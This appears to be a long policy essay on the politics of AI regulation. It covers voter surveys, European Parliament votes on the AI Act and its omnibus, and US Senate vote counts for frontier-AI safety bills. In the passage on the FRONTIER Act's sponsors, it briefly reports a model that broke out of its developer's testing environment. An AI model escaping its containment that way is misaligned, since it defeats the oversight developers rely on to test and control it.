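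However, politicians who talk about AI threats or regulation do not necessarily want to slow AI development. About 15% of the talk of threats was about falling behind in the AI economy, and someone with that fear probably wants more AI. Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media made up 36% of the talk of regulation, but a politician who wants musicians paid for training data may not want to slow AI development. Another 24% was about rules designed not to hinder innovation.

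Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to want investment, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. Governments have to answer for economic growth and often buy AI systems themselves. Gavin Newsom and Kathy Hochul, who softened AI bills passed by their own parties, were under similar pressure. But the comparison can't show that taking office changes a party's position. Following the same parties as they enter and leave government would be more convincing.

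These findings are not evidence of parties' views on catastrophic risk. A politician can call AI an opportunity for workers and still want governments to test frontier models for their ability to help build biological weapons. A speech about such tests would not be in the sample unless it also mentioned work. Some of the roughly 14,000 other speeches found by the word search may have been about loss of control, but the study did not analyze their content. Even speeches on AI and work were rare, at roughly one in 175 in early 2026, so many parties may not yet have a considered position on either subject.

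### What voters in seven countries want

Voters seem less divided than their politicians. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg used these differences to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

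People's choices depended most on whether a proposal put safety or innovation first. They chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44% of the time. They also preferred government control to self-regulation and international rules to national ones, but by margins only about a quarter as large.

People preferred safety in every country, although in China the preference was too small to be statistically clear. The other preferences varied more. People in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and China wanted governments in charge, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in China preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. China and the United States have the most powerful AI industries, so their people may see more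 to lose from sharing control.

In combined results from seven countries, left–right ideology affected neither people's support for AI regulation nor their choice between proposals. Their views depended instead on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them personally. This supports the idea that concern about AI does not come from people's existing politics. But the countries are very different, and if left-wing people wanted stricter rules in one and looser rules in another, the differences could cancel out in the combined results.

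An earlier German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), did find a political difference in telephone interviews with 1,506 people conducted in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which parties people intended to vote for and on whether they thought the planned European rules were adequate. The second finding is less informative, because asking whether the rules are too strict is close to asking whether there should be legal requirements. Both this study and Lundgren and Tallberg's could be right, because this one asked whether there should be any requirements, while Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between different kinds.

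The surveys and speeches cover different countries, periods and questions, so Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that politicians want to promote AI while the public wants safety. In the seven-country survey, people had no clear preference between government and company control in the workplace, the one area that both studies cover.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how parties vote on actual rules. The Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, regulates AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts the most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device.

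The original proposal for the EU's AI Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one during negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* reported.

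The strongest resistance to EU rules on foundation models came from national governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a centrist president, Germany a Social Democratic chancellor and Italy a right-wing prime minister, so ideology does not explain why they agreed. France and Germany did have start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

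The final Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar later chose for their pause. A code of practice written to help companies comply lists loss of control among the systemic risks, so the rules on general-purpose models are the part of the Act closest to AI risk concerns.

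Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The table compares that vote with the June 2026 vote on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed and loosened parts of the Act. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

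| Group, roughly from left to right | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| European People's Party (center right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right, until 2024) | 41–1–11 | – |
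| Patriots for Europe (far right, since 2024) | – | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right, since 2024) | – | 0–0–22 |
| No group | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |

There was no general left–right divide in the European Parliament's 2024 vote on the AI Act. On each side, 86% voted yes, counting The Left, the Greens and the Socialists as the left, and the People's Party and the groups to its right as the right. The Left was the only group that mostly voted no, and its members had wanted tighter limits, especially on police use of facial recognition. Most far-right members supported the law.

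### Delay and simplification

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but companies did not yet have the technical standards meant to explain how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standards came out only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025 to deal with this problem and to help European companies compete.

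Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Most members could agree on a delay. The harder question was whether to exempt products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, toys and medical devices, from the AI Act. Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that Parliament wanted to exempt all twelve of these sectors and that most governments disagreed.

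This dispute was partly between left and right. The right pushed for the exemptions, while the left, which was in the minority, concentrated on banning "nudifier" tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to Caroli, the left was counting on the Commission and national governments to resist the exemptions. This strategy nearly failed when Friedrich Merz, Germany's conservative chancellor, lobbied for the exemptions against the wishes of his Social Democratic coalition partners and won support from France and Italy. The same three countries had opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in 2023, when a Social Democrat led Germany, so national industry seems to have mattered at least as much as party.

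In the end, only machinery got an exemption. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, to comply, and AI built into other regulated products has until August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament press release *AI Act*. The ban on nudifier tools took effect on December 2, 2026.

Parliament approved the deal on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Under the same left-right division, 73% of the left and 58% of the right voted for it. The European Conservatives and Reformists and the two far-right groups thought the deal did not loosen the rules enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, so the vote does not show that the left was keener on loosening them. The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all. Most Greens voted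 yes anyway, perhaps because they welcomed the nudifier ban.

The pattern resembles a vote in which both ends of the political spectrum oppose the middle, but most right-wing critics abstained, which made little difference when the deal was sure to pass. The groups to the right of the People's Party have more than 190 members, yet only 68 members of the whole Parliament voted no or abstained on its earlier version in March. Many on the right therefore probably supported that version, which had wider exemptions, and objected to what the negotiators gave up.

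The groups also split by nationality. Of the French members who voted, 78% abstained, compared with 14% of Germans and no Swedes. Some of the French abstentions came from the far right, but most French liberals and Socialists abstained too (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*).

A left–right divide began to appear as the rules came closer to taking effect, mainly over how much to exempt industry. After the 2024 election, groups to the right of the People's Party also cast a larger share of the votes, 27% on the omnibus compared with 18% on the original Act. The two votes therefore differ partly because of new members and partly because the question was different. A member could support having an AI law in 2024 and still want a less demanding one in 2026.

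Critics also disagree about how much the omnibus changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Caroli is more positive about the deal but agrees that the main obligations survived. Still, the EU kept its strict approach to GM crops for decades but began to retreat on AI before most of the Act applied.

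The retreat did not affect the chapter on general-purpose models, whose rules have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. The parties fought over AI in factories and consumer products, so their votes on the omnibus are weak evidence of whether they would defend rules on frontier AI if a European developer found them expensive to follow.

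The next dispute is over the Data Omnibus, which would weaken some of Europe's privacy rules. *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) reports that national governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, and want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Industry's allies had a reason to compromise on the AI Act because, without a deal, its high-risk rules would have taken effect in August. The Data Omnibus has no such deadline. Caroli expects slower negotiations but potentially much larger changes, since the present Parliament tends to favor industry.

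## Which AI safety policies can win enough votes

Members of the European Parliament are debating how far to loosen their existing AI law. Congress has no such law, and members who want one will have to find the votes. The four older disputes give some idea of which proposals attract votes.

| Technology | Voters | Legislators | Industry strategy | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | No party gap | Split by party on voluntary labels, mixed on the compromise | United behind one weak national rule | Mandatory disclosure that overrides state laws |
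| Nuclear power | Republicans more favorable | Divided from the 1970s, closer since about 2020 | Relied on friendly committees, later sought cheaper licensing | Federal licensing, made easier in 2024 |
| Privacy | Concern in both parties | Agree on the goal, not on state laws or lawsuits | One national law without lawsuits, or none | 22 state laws, no general federal law |
| Cryptocurrency | Few cared | Republicans nearly united, Democrats split | Election spending in both parties | Stablecoin law in 2025, wider bill stalled |
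| AI | Worry in both parties, more support for rules among Democrats | Split by party on SB 1047, barely tested in Congress | Divided, with money on both sides | State transparency laws, voluntary federal commitments |

Voters' views on AI most resemble their views on GM food, and in both cases companies have wanted Congress to override state laws. But the food companies were united, while AI companies disagree with each other. The law the food companies feared also came from one small state, whereas three of the states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, have 95 of the 435 House seats.

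Nuclear power is the closest match for the danger of AI, because both debates are about rare disasters. Data centers have also given local opponents something nearby to fight, as reactors did. The main difference is that a reactor takes years to build, which gives a court or county time to delay it, while a developer can release a model to the whole world in a day.

Safety groups that value SB 53 and companies that dislike federal rules could form a blocking coalition like the one against the privacy bills. However, a privacy law affects almost every business with a website, while rules for frontier models would bind only a few developers, so fewer companies would have a reason to lobby against those rules.

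AI investors copied the crypto industry's election spending, but they face well-funded opponents, which crypto companies did not.

### How many votes each route takes

Most bills need a majority in the House and the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present but no vote in the House. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the limits on their contents would exclude most safety rules.

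Democrats will hold at least 260 House seats and Republicans at least 173 when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on December 12, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) reports that Democrats gained nine Senate seats and will have a caucus of 56. Republicans will hold the other 44 seats.

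The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Route | House votes | House Republicans needed | Senate votes | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill the president signs | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Bill passed over a veto | 290 | 28 to 30 | 67 | 11 |
| Treaty | None | None | 67 | 11 |

Overriding a veto is harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need votes from a quarter of Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about a sixth.

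*Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, gives a simple way to work out which bills can pass. It places every legislator, the president and the existing policy on one line. Each person supports a bill if it is closer to their own position than the existing policy is. The pivots matter most, because their votes take a bill from just short of a threshold to just over it. In the Senate, the pivot is the fourth most favorable Republican for a safety bill that Trump would sign, and the eleventh for one that he would veto.

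Suppose that strictness runs from 0 (no federal rules) to 10 (a ban), and that current federal policy is at 2. For anyone who wants stricter rules than that:

strictest acceptable bill = 2 × own position − current policy

In this invented example, higher numbers mean stricter policy, and current policy is at 2. Most Democrats are at 7. Trump is at 1, so he vetoes anything stricter than current policy. If the eleventh Republican senator is at 3, that senator will accept a bill as strict as 4, which is as far from 3 as current policy is. Democrats can then override a veto of a bill at 4 but not of one at 5. If the eleventh Republican is at 2 or below, nothing stricter than current policy can pass over a veto.

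Now suppose an AI accident moves Trump to 3.5, and the fourth Republican is at 4. Trump will sign a bill up to 5 and the fourth Republican will accept one up to 6, so Democrats can get a bill at 5. In this example, changing the president's mind gains them more than winning over seven extra senators.

The same 60-vote threshold also protects a law once Congress has passed it. To loosen the law, all 44 Republicans would need 16 Democrats to join them. If the sixteenth most willing Democrat is at 6, Congress cannot change an existing policy between 3 and 6. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

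The model places all members on a single line, but AI bills also divide them over how much power states should have. It also leaves out party leaders, who stopped both bipartisan privacy bills before the full House could vote. The model is still useful for showing when a majority is not enough to pass a bill.

### Finding four Republicans, or eleven

Four Republican senators could plausibly vote for an AI safety bill. In September, Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk from AI, and John Thune was working on a bill that would require testing. Public First backed Pete Ricketts, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is one of the party's more moderate members. This list is an inference from past conduct, and none of them has promised to vote for a particular bill in 2027.

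Winning the eleven Republican votes needed to override a veto is much harder. *Democratic Wave Sweeps In More Split Senate Delegations* (DeSilver, 2026) counts ten states that will have one senator from each party. Republicans from those states have the most reason to worry about voters who sometimes choose Democrats. But even if all ten joined the 56 Democrats, the total would be 66, one vote short. The ten also include Ted Cruz of Texas, who wrote the Senate version of the moratorium on state AI laws, and Bernie Moreno of Ohio, whom the crypto industry helped elect. Supporters of AI rules also lost a likely ally in the election, because Democrats won the Maine seat of Susan Collins, who had helped to remove the moratorium.

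A simple majority of senators could end the filibuster, the practice that makes 60 votes necessary. Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader on December 1 against a challenger who wanted to abolish the filibuster. According to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, Schumer has not committed either way since the election. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that Trump's veto could make even complete repeal ineffective until 2029. Repeal would probably change little for AI safety before then, because a bill Trump would veto would still need 67 senators, and a bill he would sign could probably attract four Republicans anyway.

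Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defense authorization bill. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the rules. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet platforms, and Congress overrode his veto.

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, who thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Mills considers the probability of legislation "much higher than people anticipate". Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. This may mean that investors also thought new laws were likely, but it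 is weak evidence because they were also worried that spending on AI would not pay off.

### Eight policies compared

Congress has voted on very few AI bills, so the numbers of Republicans in this table are inferences from public statements and votes on older technologies. They are based on the assumption that all 56 Democrats vote yes, which is least likely for licensing and a ban.

| Policy | Senate Republicans needed | Nearest precedent | If a president acts alone |
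|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | 4 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The next president can cancel the duty, as Trump canceled Biden's |
| Outside audits | 4 | Illinois's audit law | Voluntary promises can lapse |
| Testing before release | 4 | Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 | Easy to reverse or apply unevenly |
| Licensing before release | 11 | Nuclear reactors | Needs a law |
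| Liability | 11 | The right to sue in privacy bills | Needs a law |
| Federal standard that overrides state law | 4 | GM food labels | Needs a law |
| Ban on superintelligence | 11 | Bills to ban human cloning | Needs a law |
| Treaty | 11 | Nuclear arms treaties | The next president can leave an executive agreement |

### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a House bill on these subjects, the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Larger developers would have more duties under the bill, including describing their models, explaining how they manage risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. The largest would also face ongoing assessments by government-licensed organizations, according to the legislation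 tracker BillTrack50.

The six sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared start-ups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was worried by a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could become law. The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence also had varied reasons, but the six sponsors agreed on the text of a bill.

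The bill went to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. It will expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Most Democrats would probably support disclosure and incident reports, as would Anthropic and other developers that already have to follow SB 53. Libertarian Republicans who reject any mandate and technology investors who want light rules would likely oppose them. Some safety groups might also hold out for stronger rules. One of them thought an earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

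Audits are more contentious than disclosure because they let an outsider contradict what a company publishes. California and New York both left audits out of their final laws. But Illinois has since passed the first state law requiring yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), by Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor.

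Trump is the most important pivot for both policies. He has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, but in September he signed the Accord, which includes a request that companies hire outside auditors. It would therefore be awkward for him to call audits unreasonable. The companies may be able to persuade him. Franzen reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions that led to the Accord and circulated language that ended up in it. If the companies told Trump that they preferred one federal audit to several state ones, he would have a reason to sign. Nobody has reported that they have told him this.

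### Testing, licensing and the power to stop a model

A law that requires developers to test their models is easier to pass than one that lets officials stop a dangerous model, and a law that forbids any release without permission is the hardest of the three to pass.

Required testing has supporters in both parties, including Thune. Support for a government power to stop a model depends on the details. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan is now revising the bill and wants the government to be able to order specific changes to a model, or pause it, when its developer has not done enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

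Trahan's version would let officials act much earlier, because they can rarely prove that a catastrophe is imminent but can often show that a company's safeguards are weak. It also risks losing Republicans who supported the bill in July. The best early test of how strict a bipartisan bill can be is probably whether any of the three Republican sponsors would accept Trahan's version.

Some Republicans and companies may come to prefer a law to the current arrangement. In June the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market by letter and pressed OpenAI to limit one of its own. A law could specify when officials may do this and let companies appeal. Republicans who expect a Democratic president in 2029 have a further reason to want those limits in law.

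Licensing would probably lose nearly all Republicans and some Democrats. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new Democratic senator, campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies. But Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who hopes to lead the House Science Committee, wants rules that also foster innovation, and she was among the House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The nuclear precedent is of limited help to supporters of licensing because Congress required licenses for reactors before a commercial industry existed, so no company had to stop selling an existing product.

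### Liability

Democrats also plan to clarify when AI companies have to pay for harm their products cause. In Congress this would probably turn into the familiar dispute over lawsuits, with consumer groups and trial lawyers supporting the plan and the US Chamber of Commerce and most Republicans opposing it. A bill limited to harm to children might win more support, because Hawley and other populist Republicans have been willing to confront technology companies over chatbots.

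Gridlock in Congress hurts supporters of liability less than supporters of audits, because people can already sue under state negligence law and judges can apply it to AI without a new statute. A federal law could even leave victims worse off if it replaced state claims with a weaker federal claim, so safety advocates who make concessions to get a liability law would need to read its preemption clause carefully.

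### One standard for the whole country

A federal standard is the policy most likely to produce a deal, because it could preempt state AI laws, as Trump and the industry have asked. Trump's December 2025 order told officials to draft a law that would do this. It is unclear what Democrats could get in return.

The first bipartisan proposal required House Democrats to give up too much. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would override state laws that add duties on transparency about risks, auditing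 and incident reporting, but leave states free to protect consumers and children.

In the new Senate, a preemption bill with strict safety rules could reach 60 votes with all 56 Democrats and four Republicans, and one with weak rules could do so with all 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats. Getting 16 Democrats is possible, since 18 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the GENIUS Act on stablecoins and 21 voted for the compromise on GM labels. But Schumer will largely control what reaches the floor, and he has no reason to bring up a weak bill that most of his members dislike. So companies that want preemption will probably have to accept real safety rules, as food companies had to accept mandatory disclosure.

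The main obstacle is among Democrats, some of whom may want to protect their own states' laws. The party can lose 42 votes in the House and still pass a bill without Republicans, but California alone has 52 members, most of them Democrats. California officials helped stop the 2022 privacy bill for a similar reason. Members from New York and Illinois would also have state laws to defend. Republican votes could make up for these losses, but Democrats might have to give up a stricter provision to win each one.

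Companies also face no deadline like Vermont's. California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and companies can publish one safety plan for the whole country at little extra cost. The pressure on them would grow if more states required audits, especially if each required its own auditor.

### A ban and a treaty

A ban on superintelligence would almost certainly need enough votes to override a veto. In the House, supporters would need about 30 Republicans even if every Democrat voted yes, and not all Democrats support a ban. In the Senate, they would need 11 Republicans if every Democrat voted yes, or 21 if ten Democrats voted no. Support from Steve Bannon and other populists outside Congress has not yet brought the Sanders–Casar bill a Republican sponsor.

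Congress did not ban any of the four older technologies. Its attempts to ban human cloning are a closer comparison, because almost every member opposed making cloned babies. The House twice passed bills against cloning in the early 2000s, but the Senate never did. Some senators wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos, while others wanted to allow it for medical research. Supporters of an AI ban would face a similar dispute over research that might lead to superintelligence. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act addresses part of the problem more modestly, by including recursive self-improvement among the risks it is meant to address.

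The Senate can vote on a treaty only after the president has negotiated and submitted it. Most Democrats would probably support limits that China also accepted, but nationalist Republicans who distrust China or international bodies would probably oppose them. Zaller's account of elite cues suggests that Trump could persuade many Republicans to support a treaty that they would reject from a Democrat. If so, a Republican president would have a better chance than a Democratic one of getting 67 votes for a treaty, though Trump has given little sign of wanting one.

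Even a ratified treaty might not be enough. The United States would probably need an ordinary law to make private companies obey it, and that law would have to pass the House and meet the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Presidents can also withdraw from treaties. Trump withdrew from one with Russia on nuclear missiles in 2019. An executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote, is even easier to abandon. In 2018, Trump left the one that limited Iran's nuclear program.

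### Whether AI safety should have a party

These numbers are relevant to a dispute among people who worry about AI risk. Some argue that AI safety must avoid a party label, because a party that defined itself against safety rules could block new ones for years and repeal existing ones whenever it won. Others reply that the industry has already sided with the right, so AI safety fits naturally with the left, which is used to regulating big business. They think a neutral movement will lose its place to other critics of AI who care less about catastrophic risk.

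The AI industry is only partly aligned with the right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025, and several former technology investors advise the White House. But Leading the Future supported candidates in both parties, Anthropic funded groups that want stricter rules, and the governors who weakened safety bills in California and New York were Democrats. Companies also have reason to seek allies in whichever party runs Congress, so more of their money will probably go to Democrats now.

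Democrats can bring a lot of political energy to AI safety policy. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported shortly before the midterms that Democrats were already using anxiety about AI to rally voters for the next presidential election. After winning the midterms, they planned bills on independent testing, liability and data centers. Their committees can also hold hearings and demand documents without Republican votes or Trump's signature. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five AI companies to report cases where their tools had acted in ways the designers did not intend. From January, Democrats can back such requests with subpoenas. If the answers revealed a serious accident, the Republicans whose votes a bill needs might change their minds.

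However, the party decides how to use that political energy. Two days after the election, Schumer listed protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs among his priorities for 2027. This makes political sense because voters see their electricity bills every month. But if Congress focused on electricity prices, it could do a lot about AI without making frontier models any safer.

When the parties divide over an issue, each can get more of what it wants in the states it runs while Congress does little, as happened with gun control. Gun control was once mainly about fighting crime, but it became partisan after the National Rifle Association turned to defending gun rights in 1977. Many Republican states have since dropped permit requirements for carrying guns, while many Democratic states have made it easier to take guns from dangerous people.

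A similar division would probably do less damage to AI safety. Guns cross state borders, so a strict state suffers from its neighbor's weak laws. There are few frontier developers, and most are in California, so a safety rule that binds them there can protect people in Texas even if the Texas legislature opposes it. This works only if Congress does not override the state laws, and for now Republicans would need 16 Democratic senators to do that. Gridlock therefore protects SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it also blocks stronger federal rules.

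### How bipartisan bills grow

*How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) suggests where a neutral strategy is likely to run into trouble. It uses records of which members signed each bill from 1973 to 2025 to measure how far the party mix of a bill's sponsors differed from that of a random selection of members. A score of 0 means no difference, a positive score means more Democrats than in a random selection, and a negative score means fewer.

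| Sponsors of a House bill | Led by a Democrat | Led by a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| A few dozen | up to +0.84 | down to −0.50 |
| 239 to 433 | +0.48 | −0.25 |

Small groups of sponsors were the most bipartisan, and they stayed that way as Congress became more polarized, while groups of a few dozen members became much more partisan. The even party split among the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors is therefore fairly ordinary for a bill with so few sponsors, and it is weak evidence that many other Republicans would join. Recruiting several dozen more sponsors will be harder.

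Pereira and colleagues also found that members' earlier ties to a bill's existing cosponsors were a better predictor of who would sign on than ties to its main sponsor. If the connection is causal, advocates should look for Republicans who have many close colleagues, even if those Republicans are not well known. However, the study measured signatures rather than votes, and symbolic bills, which members can sign without giving anything up, tend to have especially large groups of sponsors.

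### When the danger might come

Whether to align with a party depends heavily on when someone expects the danger. Until January 2029, a bill that only Democrats support cannot become law if Trump vetoes it. After that, a Democratic president and a simple Senate majority willing to end the filibuster could pass one without any Republicans. People who expect dangerous systems within two years therefore need Republican votes now, while those who expect them in ten years could help Democrats write an ambitious program and wait. Trahan takes the more urgent view, arguing that the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds in the next two years.

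A law that one party passes alone can last. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they controlled Congress and the presidency. But the long wait for such a law does more harm in AI than in health care, because the public becomes less safe if models keep becoming more capable while the rules stay the same.

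One party can also lead on an issue without making the other a permanent opponent. Republicans led on crypto, and enough Democrats had their own reasons to support the GENIUS Act that it passed. Democrats could lead on AI safety if some Republicans found reasons to support it that appealed to their own voters. Houchin, for example, argued that guardrails would help the country stay ahead of its adversaries.

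That argument has to compete with the more familiar one that regulation would let China get ahead. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) explains that Trump and many Republicans want the United States to develop advanced AI before China does. Trahan considers the China argument debunked because leading AI companies have stayed in California since the state's frontier AI law took effect in January. But eleven months under a transparency law cannot show what would happen under a law that delayed a model's release.

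AI safety groups have limited control over whether their cause becomes associated with one party. Presidents, party leaders and donors have more, and Trump has already told his supporters that fear of AI is a hoax. Neutral groups cannot stop other Republicans from repeating that claim when Democrats hold their hearings. But they have some influence over what goes into a bill, including whether it has a provision that a Republican senator could defend in a primary.
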